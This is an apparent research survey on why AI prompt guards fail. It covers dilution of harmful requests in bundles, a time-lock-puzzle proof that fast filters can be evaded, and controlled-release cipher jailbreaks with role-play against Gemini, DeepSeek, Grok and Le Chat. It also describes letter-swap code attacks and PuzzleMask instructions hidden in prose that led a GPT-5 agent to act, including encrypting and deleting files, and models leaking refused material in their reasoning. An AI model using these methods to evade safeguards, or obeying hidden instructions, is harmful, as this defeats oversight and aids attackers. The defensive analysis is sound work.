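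Even a filter that did take an average could catch bundled requests if it used a low threshold. All 50 harmless exercises scored below 0.103, so a threshold at that level would have flagged none of them on their own, and it would still have caught the plagiarism request in a bundle of nine. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a similar result for a detector that monitors a model's internal activations. Eight added sentences usually defeated the detector at its original threshold, but a recalibrated threshold, which wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, still worked with 256 added sentences.

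A filter can avoid dilution by scoring each part of a message separately and using the highest score. The plagiarism request would then score 0.9975 however many unrelated tasks came with it.

Checking each part of a message separately also leads a filter to flag more harmless messages, because every part is another chance for a mistake. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless parts, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 10% of harmless messages with ten parts and 39% of those with 50.

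The error rate for single sentences can be much higher than 1%. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also gave their models one sentence at a time. On a set of online comments, Llama 3 8B found 98% of the toxic sentences, but only 28% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. About 11% of the set was toxic, so the model must have wrongly flagged roughly 30% of the harmless sentences. If mistakes at that rate were independent, 97% of harmless ten-sentence messages would contain at least one flagged sentence.

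The models missed more of the harmful sentences when the researchers gave them many sentences at once, and they missed even more as the researchers added harmless ones. On shorter texts, though, a larger share of what Llama 3 flagged was sometimes harmful. These were general models looking for abusive comments, so the trade-off probably applies to filters that look for dangerous requests, but the exact figures won't. Judging a sentence often requires its context. For example, a programmer who asks how to kill all the children of a process is talking about computer programs, but only the rest of the message makes that clear.

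Training can reduce this drawback. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that deletes pieces of a prompt, checks every shortened version with a filter and flags the prompt if any version looks harmful. It is meant for attacks that add a short string of text, often nonsense, to a harmful request. If the filter catches the plain request, the defence is guaranteed to catch the same request with any such addition up to a set length.

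The defence still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 as the filter, and 98% with a small classifier, when it deleted up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the end. Allowing the deletion anywhere in the prompt created many more versions to check, and Llama 2's accuracy fell faster. The small classifier still labelled 98.3% of safe prompts correctly with deletions of up to 30 tokens. Kumar and colleagues think this is because they had trained it on fragments of safe prompts. The shortened versions also overlap heavily, so the filter's mistakes on them are far from independent. This should keep false positives lower than in the calculation above.

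The extra checks raised the average time per prompt from 0.02 to 0.30 seconds when deleting up to 30 tokens in a row, and to 28 seconds when deleting up to six scattered tokens. The guarantee is also of little use against bundling, because bundling adds whole tasks and usually rewords the request.

Checking a bundle task by task would need far fewer checks, but the filter would first have to work out where one task ends and the next begins. In the plagiarism example, Qwen3-32B put the harmful request and the grammar question into a single sentence, so splitting the message at full stops would not separate them. A more capable model could probably separate the tasks, but it would take more computing time for every message. Taking the highest score only helps if at least one part looks harmful by itself. In *Prompt Overflow*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that filters which check long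 prompts in segments can miss a harmful request when no single segment reveals it.

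## The proof that a fast filter cannot catch every harmful prompt

Better training can help a prompt guard spot a harmful task in a bundle or an unsafe topic in a story. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some target models, no training can make a guard catch every harmful prompt if the guard has much less computing time than the model. Their proof inspired controlled-release prompting, a practical attack on chat services. A revised version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds some small experiments.

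### A puzzle with a fixed number of steps

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) proposed them as a way to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a chosen amount of time had passed.

A toy version starts with the number 2 and squares it ten times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 253. The first two squarings give 4 and 16. The third gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 3. The other seven give 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and finally 71, which is the solution.

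Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so ten people sharing the work would finish no sooner than one (Rivest, 2019, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*).

Someone who knows that 253 = 11 × 23 can take a shortcut. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2^1024, because the exponent doubles each time. The remainders of powers of 2 repeat whenever the exponent grows by (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220. Dividing 1,024 by 220 leaves 144, so 2^1024 has the same remainder as 2^144. This equals 2^128 × 2^16, whose remainders, 36 and 9, are already in the list above. Multiplying them gives 324, which leaves 71 when divided by 253.

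The shortcut saves almost nothing with ten squarings, but with a million it reduces the exponent to 56 and gives the solution, 163, after a few dozen multiplications.

Anyone can find the factors of 253, so the toy puzzle causes no real delay. A real puzzle multiplies two primes with hundreds of digits each. Someone who doesn't know the primes can't work out the number that plays the role of 220, and nobody has published a fast way to recover such primes from their product with an ordinary computer. In September 2026, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reported factoring a 270-digit number with the help of Claude. But non-quantum computers still can't factor 2,048-bit numbers, which have 617 digits, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

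A time-lock puzzle fixes the number of steps but not how long each step takes. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle that needed about 80 trillion squarings. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* reports that a Belgian programmer solved it in 2019 after three and a half years of computing, 15 years earlier than expected. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that a second team was then about to finish after only two months. Nobody had found a way to skip the squarings, but each one took much less time than Rivest had predicted.

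### How the request disappears into an innocent prompt

Ball and colleagues start with a program that writes innocent prompts, as a language model could do by imitating a service's ordinary users. The prompt guard has to let nearly all of these prompts through. The attacker wants to send a harmful request that looks just like one of them.

The attacker makes a time-lock puzzle, solves it through the shortcut, and uses the solution as a key to encrypt the harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request would look odd in a chat message, so the attacker turns them into a string of zeros and ones that resembles coin tosses. The puzzle includes a product of two primes, which is not a typical random number, so the string contains only a scrambled and slightly shortened version of that product. The target model later has to try every number that fits.

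The attacker then uses this string to write the prompt with a language model. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a random number normally determines which one comes next. The attacker replaces the random numbers with the string.

Suppose the program is equally likely to ask for a quick or a simple recipe, for soup or salad, and for Monday or Friday. If 0 stands for the first option and 1 for the second, the string 101 produces a request for a simple soup recipe for Friday. Anyone with the same program can see which options the request contains and recover 101.

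Real probabilities are rarely so even. Suppose a word has a probability of three quarters. The attacker uses two bits (zeros or ones) to make the choice, and three of the four possible pairs lead to that word, so a reader who sees it can't tell which of the three the attacker had. Ball and colleagues solve this by carrying the leftover randomness into the choice of later words, so the reader can eventually recover the whole string.

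The target model in the proof recovers the string from the prompt, does all the squarings and decrypts the request. If the decrypted text is on a list of harmful requests, the model answers that request. Otherwise it answers the prompt as written. An innocent prompt also contains a string, but decrypting it gives gibberish that almost never matches the list.

The guard may have the same program and read the same string, but it cannot do the squarings in the time it has. Without the solution, the attacker's string looks like coin tosses. A guard that could reliably separate disguised prompts from innocent ones could also quickly tell time-lock puzzles from coin tosses, which the proof assumes is impossible. The guard therefore has to treat both kinds of prompt almost alike, so if it lets through 99% of innocent prompts, it will also let through about 99% of disguised ones. Adding training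 examples or running many copies of the guard in parallel would not change this.

### What has to be true for the proof to work

Innocent prompts must leave enough free choice to carry the puzzle. With a 2,048-bit number, the random starting value, which replaces the 2 of the toy version, takes about 2,048 bits. If each word offered as much choice as five coin tosses, the starting value alone would need about 400 words. On a service where people only ask short questions, the attacker would have no room for the puzzle.

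The hidden request also has to be very short. In the full theorem, its length grows only with the logarithm of the security parameter, the number that sets the size of the puzzle.

The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no other shortcut, and they rely on decades of experience in cryptography. A large enough quantum computer would break puzzles based on repeated squaring. Other puzzles may resist quantum computers, but the full proof covers only repeated squaring, and they leave the extension to future work.

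Such assumptions can fail. In December 2026 Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed a new discovery that threatens some encryption now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The agency declined to name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether factoring is affected. If factoring became easy, a guard could use the same shortcut as the attacker.

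The theorem also requires the guard to be much faster than the target model. If the model has time for *t* steps, the theorem covers guards that take far fewer than *t*^ε steps, where ε is some fixed number below 1. If ε were one half and the model had time for a trillion steps, the theorem would cover guards that take far fewer than a million. The theorem doesn't give the value of ε, so it doesn't automatically cover a guard with a tenth of the model's computing time.

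Ball and colleagues argue that the gap is realistic because Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters and models like GPT-5 are much larger. But size is an imperfect measure here, because a larger model does more of its work in parallel and the squarings have to be done one after another. A real target model would get the extra steps mainly by reasoning at length or running a program.

### Is the model too artificial?

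The target model in the proof searches the word choices in a recipe request for hidden puzzles because Ball and colleagues built it to do so. Ordinary language models don't do this, and the researchers concede in their 2025 paper that the behaviour may be "contrived".

The proof implies that, for any ordinary model, somebody could build an altered version that a fast guard can't protect, but this doesn't mean the ordinary model is already open to the attack. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain both points in *Lecture 18*, their student notes on a lecture by Greg Gluch, one of the researchers behind the proof.

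One of several replies from Ball and colleagues is that an outside body may have to filter a model it can't inspect. Its filter should therefore work for every possible model, and a single counterexample shows that it doesn't. This is a good argument against a regulator who wants a guarantee for a model that nobody outside the company has examined. It is weaker for a company that trained the model itself and has no reason to build in a puzzle solver.

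The 2025 paper also cites cryptography, where flaws that first looked artificial have later caused real damage. It gives the example of a 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum blockchain, in which thieves took more than 60 million dollars through a weakness that experts had regarded as a theoretical edge case. The attack shows that such flaws can cause real damage, but one case is little evidence of how often they do.

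The 2026 paper adds that existing models already behave somewhat like the one in the proof, because they will decode a hidden request and then answer it. This is the most practical of the replies, but it is weaker than the theorem, whose disguised prompts contain no visible sign of a hidden request. An ordinary model has to be told to decode something, so the prompt contains visibly encoded text and instructions for reading it. A guard could learn to block such prompts without decoding them, though it would also block some harmless ones.

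The experiments in the 2026 paper have the same limitation. Ball and colleagues sent 1,097 jailbreak prompts to two filters from 2024. Llama Guard 2 let 34% of them through, and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers encoded the prompts with a simple letter-shifting cipher, the figures rose to 88% and 92%.

The filters did poorly, but a short program can undo that cipher almost instantly by trying every possible shift. Llama Guard 2 failed because it had not learned to deal with such text, and a developer could add a decoding step without contradicting any theorem. The percentages also measure only how many prompts passed the filter, not whether a model could then decode and answer them. For a more capable target model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper gives two successful examples but no success rate.

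### Answers whose harm nobody can see yet

Ball and colleagues also proved a theorem about output filters. Their filter receives both the prompt and the answer, so the result covers exchange classifiers too. It applies even to filters with more computing time than the target model.

Here the model hides the puzzle in its answer, using the same trick with word choices. The paper defines harm by a measure that solves the puzzle and rates the answer by what the puzzle contains. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this measure, which stands for the answer's eventual consequences in the world. The filter can't separate harmful answers from safe ones because they look the same until somebody solves the puzzle.

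This has little to do with a typical jailbreak, where the attacker wants instructions a person can read and follow. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a harder case is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of clients.

An attacker could still use a weaker version of the theorem's idea by having the model lock its answer in a puzzle that takes a day to solve. The attacker could wait that long, but a filter with only a second or two could not. The theorem itself uses puzzles so long that no real user could solve them. The attack would need a target model that is able and willing to lock its answers.

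### Defences that the proof leaves open

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes that there will always be a way past whatever protections developers build. That claim is much broader than the theorem about prompts, which concerns fast guards and specially built models. A fast guard may still catch every plain harmful request and every jailbreak in circulation. Experiments are needed to measure how often deployed guards fail on ordinary attacks.

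Safety training is also unaffected. The altered model decrypts a request, passes it to the original model and returns that model's answer, so the attacker gets a refusal if the original model would refuse the same request in plain text. The attack works in the proof because Ball and colleagues start with a model that answers harmful requests.

The main theorem also doesn't rule out a guard with as much computing time as the target model. Such a guard could solve the puzzle and read the request, although Marinov and Fitzgerald caution that other attacks might fool it. Ball and colleagues see little point in a guard this powerful, because a company could use it in place of the target model, and someone would have to make sure the guard was safe. But solving a time-lock puzzle takes time and hardly any intelligence, so a simple program that can't answer prompts could do the squarings.

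The theorem shows that, for some models, a guard far weaker than the model is not enough. It doesn't establish how strong a guard would be enough for the models people actually use. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety must get at least as many resources as capability, which is a more exact rule than the theorem supports.

Two more theorems cover guards with more computing time than the target model. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key. In the other, the model has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a request. In both cases, someone would have to plant a secret key in the model beforehand, so the attack is more a backdoor than a jailbreak.

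The theorem creates a problem for services that screen in two stages, because the fast classifier cannot pick out the disguised prompts to send to the slower model. The service would have to run the slow check on every message or on a random sample. Monitoring after the answer does not have to be fast, so it could still find the harmful request.

A filter could also reword each prompt before the target model receives it. The hidden string depends on the exact words, so a thorough rewording would destroy it. Ball and colleagues proved that rewording can fail too, but only for a filter restricted to edits that a watermark would survive. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a text that identifies the model that wrote it. They note that no existing watermark is known to survive every kind of edit. Rewording can also damage harmless prompts, especially those that contain code or ask about the exact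 wording of a contract.

All of these filters work from outside the target model. Ball and colleagues argue that judging harm can't be left entirely to outside checks, and that government auditors should have access to a model's weights (its parameters). Access to the model's internal workings could also help a filter, because the model has already solved the puzzle and decrypted the request by the time it starts to answer. A monitor that can read those workings might find the request without doing any squaring itself.

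## Controlled-release prompting tested on four chat services

Controlled-release prompting turns the idea behind the proof into an attack on ordinary chat services. The attacker encodes a harmful request with a simple cipher and asks the target model to decode it, expecting that the prompt guard lacks the resources to do the same. Fairoze, Garg, Lee and Wang first posted the method in October 2025, and an extended version of their study appeared at USENIX Security in 2026. They found that it worked on the 2025 models behind Google Gemini, DeepSeek Chat, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Le Chat.

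The attack is much cruder than the one in the proof, which needs an innocent-looking prompt and a specially built model. Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues left the encoded text visible and used the services unmodified. "We didn't really use any actual cryptography," Fairoze told Quanta Magazine.

### Decode first, act later

The attack takes two turns. The first message contains text encoded with a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another. For example, if every letter moved one place along the alphabet, "lemon" would become "mfnpo". The message also gives the key and asks the model to decode the text step by step and show the result. In the second message, the attacker asks the model to respond to the decoded text.

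The encoded text contains both the harmful request and a well-known kind of role-play jailbreak. The cipher is meant to get the text past the prompt guard, and the role-play is meant to overcome the model's safety training.

Examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest why an attacker would want both a jailbreak and a cipher. Gemini refused a plain request for help attacking a website and explained that such attacks are illegal. When the researchers sent a role-play jailbreak without a cipher, Gemini returned only a short error message. The refusal seems to come from safety training and the error from a filter, although an outsider can't be sure of either.

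Fairoze and colleagues used two turns because models sometimes ignored an instruction to act when it came at the end of one long message. The second message is also harmless when read alone.

By that point, however, the conversation contains the decoded request in plain English. A guard that rereads the whole conversation before the second answer would not have to decode anything. The attack therefore depends on the service not checking what its own model has just written. Even a slow check would have some extra time, because the model doesn't produce a harmful answer until the attacker sends the second message.

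### Using up the guard's time or space

Timed release, one of the method's two variants, requires many decoding steps. A language model that decodes a long text without running a program has to write out the work a few letters at a time, and each piece of text it writes takes more computing. The target model can write thousands of words, but many guards classify a message after reading it once, so they cannot work through a cipher.

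Spaced release makes the encoded text too long for the guard to process at once. Zhou and colleagues explain that guards tend to have strict limits on input length because longer inputs take more time and money to process. Many guards therefore check a long prompt in segments, whereas the target model can combine pieces from anywhere in it.

*LongGuard* (2026) proposes two ways to help filters with long inputs, including checking the text in chunks. Both restored detection on five benchmarks without retraining, though with a trade-off between performance and cost. Chunking would probably be less effective against spaced release, since each chunk would still be encoded.

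Fairoze and colleagues distinguish this resource asymmetry from a guard's inability to understand a code. A guard that has never learned Zulu needs training, rather than extra time, to read a request in Zulu, and they argue that better guards can defeat such attacks. They argue that controlled release, however, will work as long as the guard has far fewer resources than the target model. Even a guard that understands substitution ciphers can't decode a long one if it has only a fraction of a second to respond.

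The clearest support from a live service is that timed release started to work on Gemini only when messages reached roughly 800 tokens, which is short for a modern chat model. A guard that couldn't read the cipher should have missed shorter messages too. But this evidence is indirect, because longer messages can also weaken the target model's own refusals, and the researchers could see only what the service returned.

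### Twelve requests under four conditions

Fairoze and colleagues used 12 harmful requests to compare controlled-release prompting with three other methods: sending the request plainly, adding a known role-play jailbreak without encoding, and using an older kind of cipher attack that makes the model answer in code as well. The table shows how many of the 12 requests succeeded with each method. The figures in brackets also include cases where the model refused in its answer but apparently revealed the harmful material in its visible reasoning.

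| Model | Plain request | Known jailbreak, not encoded | Older cipher attack | Timed release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Grok 3 | 2 | 5 (11) | 0 | 12 |
| Mistral's Magistral | 3 (6) | 11 | 0 | 11 |

On the fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, timed release also worked where the comparison methods failed.

Encoding the known jailbreak clearly raised its success rate only on Gemini and DeepSeek. On Magistral, the known jailbreak already succeeded on 11 of the 12 requests (92%), and encoding it brought no improvement. On Grok, the known jailbreak also reached 92% if leaks in the model's reasoning count as successes. They should count when an attacker only wants the information, but a service that hid the reasoning would have revealed much less.

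The results for Grok and Magistral also provide little evidence about prompt guards. Both services let a well-known jailbreak through in plain English, so there is no sign that either had an effective guard for the cipher to bypass.

On DeepSeek, the known jailbreak did slightly worse than asking plainly. DeepSeek may have learned to recognise its wording, which has circulated for years. If so, a newly written role-play might have worked without any cipher. The study shows that encoding can make a jailbreak work on a service that blocks the unencoded version, but it doesn't show that encoding was necessary.

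Twelve requests are enough to show a large difference but not a small one. A method that works 78% of the time would succeed on all 12 requests in about one test out of 20. DeepSeek's change from zero to 12 is far too large to be luck, but Grok's change from 11 to 12 could easily be.

### Why the older cipher attack scored zero

In the published Gemini example of the older cipher attack, Gemini accepted the encoded request and tried to answer it in the same code. The decoded answer was full of misspelt and invented words and contained nothing an attacker could use. The column of zeros for this attack therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the services detected it.

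This is an extreme case of the jailbreak tax. The model has to plan an answer and encode it at the same time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash could not do both. Controlled release avoids the problem because the model decodes the request first and then answers in ordinary English.

Fairoze and colleagues conclude that the attack's structure explains its success, because the same cipher failed every time in one arrangement and almost always worked in the other. But the encoded text also differs. In the published example of the older attack, it contains only the bare request, while in controlled release it also includes a role-play jailbreak. A fairer comparison would encode the same text in both. Measuring how often the models answer a bare request after decoding it would also separate the cipher's contribution from that of the role-play.

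The researchers also used their method to make Gemini 2.5 Pro recite ten children's books, and timed release recovered 93.8% of the words on average. The role-play jailbreak without a cipher scored only 1.8 percentage points lower across the study's three measures, so encoding added little.

The cipher can also hide other blocked instructions. An older attack has a model repeat one word until it starts producing other text, which occasionally includes passages from its training data. When the researchers encoded this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated "poem" thousands of times and then began to discuss flowers, while GPT-5-mini kept repeating its word. The researchers did not try to extract training data this way. In an earlier study of Gemini 1.5 Pro, only 0.35% of the text produced after the model stopped repeating came word for word from the training data.

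### Fourteen prompt guards

Fairoze and colleagues also tested 14 prompt guards with publicly available weights. This let them study the guards alone, which they couldn't do on the chat services. Several guards detected almost none of the encoded prompts, but a few that need little compute had high scores. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could detect the attack when used as a guard, but with up to 70 times the delay.

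DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the target models, and as a target it carried out all 12 requests. A model may therefore be able to recognise an attack when asked to judge a message, yet comply with the same attack when asked to respond.

Fairoze and colleagues conclude that even guards that can reason don't reliably detect the attack without an impractical amount of computing. Some guards that use little computing scored high, which seems to contradict this conclusion, but whether it does depends on why those guards flagged the prompts.

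A guard can catch an encoded prompt by decoding it and finding the harmful request, but this is slow. It can more quickly flag any message that consists mostly of gibberish and a key, though it will then also flag harmless messages in the same cipher, such as a soup recipe.

A high detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, preferably measured on harmless texts in the same cipher. If a guard flags 95% of the harmful ciphertexts and 94% of the harmless ones, it barely distinguishes between them. PromptGuard had an even higher false positive rate in the tests by Xin and colleagues, where it flagged every harmless request.

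A guard's detection rate also depends on its threshold. If a guard scores every encoded prompt between 0.42 and 0.48, it detects none of them at a threshold of 0.5 and all of them at 0.4, though it is no better at decoding the cipher. Two guards with very different detection rates may therefore differ mainly in their thresholds. To compare them fairly, researchers would set the thresholds so that each guard wrongly flags the same share of harmless messages, then count the attacks each one catches.

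### Could a service just block encoded text?

Fairoze and colleagues consider it unrealistic to block decoding requests, because decoding is useful to ordinary users. People ask chat models to solve puzzles, explain cryptography homework and read data that a program has encoded.

The number of harmless messages blocked depends on how common encoded text is. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, 2,000 contain encoded text and 20 of those are attacks. Blocking all 2,000 would stop 1,980 harmless messages, or about 0.2% of the traffic. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly block about five times as many. On a service for programmers, encoded text might be far more common and blocking it might be unacceptable.

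A less drastic option is to send encoded messages to a slower guard. Fairoze and colleagues argue that the fast first stage won't recognise which messages need a closer look, the same problem the theorem creates for two-stage screening. They also tested YuFeng-XGuard, a guard that can follow a quick verdict with deeper analysis, and report that this did not solve the problem.

Their argument is strong against a first stage that checks for harmful content, because the encoding hides it. It is weaker if the first stage checks for encoding, which is in plain view here, and passes encoded text to a slower model without having to interpret it. A better-disguised encoding would be harder to detect.

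The 70-fold delay may also be less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a guard that normally takes 0.03 seconds would take about two seconds. A service could run the slow guard and the target model at the same time and hold back the answer until the guard finished. The target model also needs time to decode the message, so the user might notice little extra delay. The service would still have to pay for the computing, which is affordable for a small share of messages but could be very expensive for all of them.

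### A cipher that software can undo

Unlike a real time-lock puzzle, a substitution cipher can be solved quickly, especially when the attacker includes the key. A short program can look up each letter in a table and decode several thousand letters in well under a millisecond. Decoding is slow only for a language model that writes out every step. Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge this difference by calling their ciphers "pseudo" time-lock puzzles.

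A small guard with such a program could decode the text before checking it, which would remove the resource asymmetry for this cipher. The program needs no training, and it works for every arrangement of the alphabet once it has the key. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, points out that there are about 4 × 10^26 arrangements, far too many to include in a guard's training.

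Fairoze and colleagues reply that attackers can always invent another encoding. This is a serious problem for a guard that relies on a fixed set of decoders, because the attacker needs only one scheme that the defender has missed. A guard that could read any set of instructions and write its own decoder would avoid the problem, but it would have to be much more capable than today's small guards.

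Attackers also need an encoding that the target model can decode, however well it hides the request. They have to explain a new scheme clearly enough for the model to follow, and the model has to decode a long text with few mistakes.

An attacker might also return to the original idea and use a real time-lock puzzle. This would be impractical for a model that has to write out every squaring, but many chat services now let their models run programs. The program for solving such a puzzle is short. The guard would then have no fast way to decode the request, though its input would still include a large puzzle and an instruction to solve it.

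### The services that resisted

ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI resisted the attack. Fairoze and colleagues think that these services have more advanced output filters, and they recommend that other companies shift their attention from prompts to answers. Output filtering would work well against this attack, because the target model writes out the decoded jailbreak at the end of the first turn. A filter could stop the conversation there, before the model starts the harmful answer.

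The researchers could not see inside the services, so output filtering is only their best guess at the reason for failure, and they name safety training as another possibility. They also cite OpenAI's "safe-completion" training as an example of the shift towards checking answers, but it trains the target model itself and does not add a separate filter. Output filtering and safety training can be hard to tell apart from outside a service.

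The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the successful services. A company can add an output filter to its existing model, and a small developer can add one to somebody else's open model, but most small developers can't afford large-scale safety training. Fairoze and colleagues expect the safety gap between open models and commercial services to widen because the freely available input filters are easy to get around, and they call for more work on open output filters.

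Output filters also have to check any reasoning that users can see. On DeepSeek Chat, Le Chat and Grok, the researchers found cases in which a model refused a plain harmful request but revealed the requested material in its reasoning. In one example, they asked Magistral for a social media post that encouraged drunk driving or drug use. The final answer was a safety message, but the reasoning included a short draft of the post, written as an example of what the model should not publish.

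### How companies responded

Fairoze and colleagues informed all the affected companies and warn that their examples may no longer work. None of the companies seems to have replied publicly or announced a specific fix.

Companies rarely reply publicly to jailbreak reports. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's reward programme excludes jailbreaks, although Google still encourages researchers to report them. According to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, after the security company Adversa AI reported a different attack using encrypted prompts in June 2026, xAI did not reply, and the attack became less successful on Gemini for unknown reasons.

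Rivasseau reported his own cipher attack to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in April and May 2026. OpenAI replied within days and passed his findings to the teams responsible. Google did not reply to his two reports. He got no useful response from Anthropic's safety address, but a researcher at the company answered him directly and promised to circulate the details.

### What is known about newer models

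There appears to be no published test of controlled-release prompting on the models of 2026. Rivasseau's study is the closest substitute, but it differs in important ways. He taught the models to converse in a code that swapped pairs of letters, so both the request and the answer were encoded, and he switched off the models' reasoning. The table shows how many of five tries succeeded.

| Model | Pairs of letters swapped | Successes out of 5 |
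|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 or more | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3, chosen to disguise a key word | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 or more | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, combined with Crescendo | 10 | 5 |

The successes were not equally serious. Sonnet 4.5 gave few details and often stopped before finishing. The combined attack on GPT-5.5 got its perfect score on a standard test request from the original Crescendo work, but the model produced gibberish when Rivasseau asked for more difficult material.

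The study suggests that the older cipher attack is no longer a weak baseline for controlled release. Rivasseau got only vague or garbled answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, just as Fairoze and colleagues did, but Gemini 3 Flash could hold a conversation in cipher. As models get better at using ciphers, the jailbreak tax (the loss in answer quality caused by a jailbreak) falls. An attacker can then keep the answer encoded too, which hides it from an output filter that can't read the cipher. Controlled release lacks this protection because its answer is in plain English.

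Rivasseau suggests that a difficult code overrides a model's safety training but not its tendency to help. His results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models may have reacted more to the most revealing word in the request than to the difficulty of the code. With his standard list of swaps, that word became hard to recognise at about seven pairs, the point at which Sonnet 4 began to comply every time. On Sonnet 4.5, three pairs were enough when he chose them to disguise that word. However, Gemini 3 Flash needed ten pairs before it complied every time.

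He switched off reasoning because, with it on, the models translated the request into English before answering. The request still got past the filters, but it no longer overcame the models' safety training. Controlled release deliberately makes the model translate the request, so newer models may understand the harmful request and refuse it, unless the role-play inside the encoded text still works.

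GPT-5.5 provides some evidence that safety training can work without reasoning. It usually refused Rivasseau's requests and wrote its refusals in the code. OpenAI's filters had let the exchange through, so the refusals must have come from the model itself. This doesn't explain why ChatGPT resisted controlled release in 2025, but it shows that a service can withstand an encoded request without an output filter that understands it.

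Some of the models changed soon after Rivasseau's reports. By June 5, Gemini 3 Flash was giving shorter answers with less harmful detail. Claude Fable 5, released that month, returned an error when a user tried to switch off its reasoning. Rivasseau had recommended that Anthropic make reasoning mandatory and hopes his report contributed to the change, but he has no confirmation. He expects mandatory reasoning to stop his attack on the newer Claude models in most cases, though encoded messages may still get past their filters.

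FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, which included text encodings, found roughly the same split between companies as the 2025 study, with Grok and Gemini more vulnerable. Because FAR.AI tested combinations of techniques, its totals don't show how much the encodings contributed or whether controlled release still works on Grok and Gemini.

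## PuzzleMask and encrypted web pages: hidden instructions that reach AI agents

Controlled-release prompting produces a harmful answer for the attacker to read. Many chat services now also let their models run programs, open web pages and change files. Developers call a model with such tools an agent. An agent can decode payloads that a model without tools could not, and it can act on what it finds. Two attacks from August and September 2026 exploit these abilities.

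### An instruction inside ordinary prose

PuzzleMask hides a short instruction in a passage of normal English, with no ciphertext, emojis or invisible characters. The passage can be about almost anything, including furniture assembly, according to Check Point Research's *PuzzleMask* (2026). A prompt guard that scans it quickly detects nothing unusual, but a more capable model that has time to reason and can run code can find and follow the instruction. Check Point, a security company, has withheld the details of how to construct these passages.

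They used an automated process to write 23 such prompts and tried them on four prompt guards. Two were small general models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The third, gpt-oss-safeguard, is a reasoning model that applies whatever policy its user writes. They tested these three on all 23 prompts and the fourth, Llama Guard 3, on only the five that its built-in rules covered. Every guard blocked the hidden instructions in plain form, but none flagged any of the disguised prompts.

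The target model was the August 2025 version of GPT-5, with its reasoning set to high and a tool for running Python programs. It recovered and carried out the hidden instruction in 17 of 18 attempts. In each successful attempt, it reasoned for more than a minute and ran more than two programs.

The prompts contained only three different instructions. Sixteen asked for the last word of a "flag", a file of secret text like those used in hacking competitions. Five asked for the lyrics of the song "Macarena", and two told the model to encrypt a folder of documents and delete the originals. All the files were mock-ups. Of the 18 attempts on GPT-5, 16 tested the same instruction and only two tested a destructive one.

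Check Point Research calculates with 95% confidence that at least 85.7% of such prompts would get past each of the three guards tested on the full set. The calculation assumes that the 23 prompts are independent, although they were constructed the same way and share instructions. The test is good evidence that these guards miss this kind of prompt, but much weaker evidence about newer guards or longer instructions. Even a short instruction can take more than 15 minutes to hide, and longer ones quickly become impractical.

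PuzzleMask delivers an instruction to the target model but does nothing to make the model follow it, so the researchers stress that it is not itself a jailbreak. They didn't try the "Macarena" prompts on GPT-5 because they expected it to recover the request and then refuse to print copyrighted lyrics. To get forbidden content, an attacker would also have to hide a jailbreak in the passage, much as controlled-release prompting encodes a role-play along with the request. Nobody has shown that this works with PuzzleMask, and the limit on length makes it difficult for now.

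### Paraphrasing the input, and other defences

One defence is to have a model paraphrase each message before the target model receives it. This should destroy a PuzzleMask instruction. Check Point Research considers this almost certain because of how the prompts are built, but reports no test. Paraphrasing would also destroy the hidden string in the proof about fast filters.

The paraphrasing model doesn't have to detect the hidden instruction, so a small, fast model might be enough. In that case, the attacker would no longer benefit from the resource asymmetry that protects them from a prompt guard.

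Paraphrasing does little against attacks that depend on meaning. A faithful paraphrase of a Deceptive Delight story would still contain the unsafe topic. Paraphrasing also delays every message, and someone who asked for a cover letter to be proofread would get corrections to the paraphrase instead of their own text.

The researchers also added one sentence to a guard's policy, telling it to reject any text containing a particular kind of phrase. GPT-4o mini, which had missed all 23 prompts, then caught all 23 and cited the right phrase each time.

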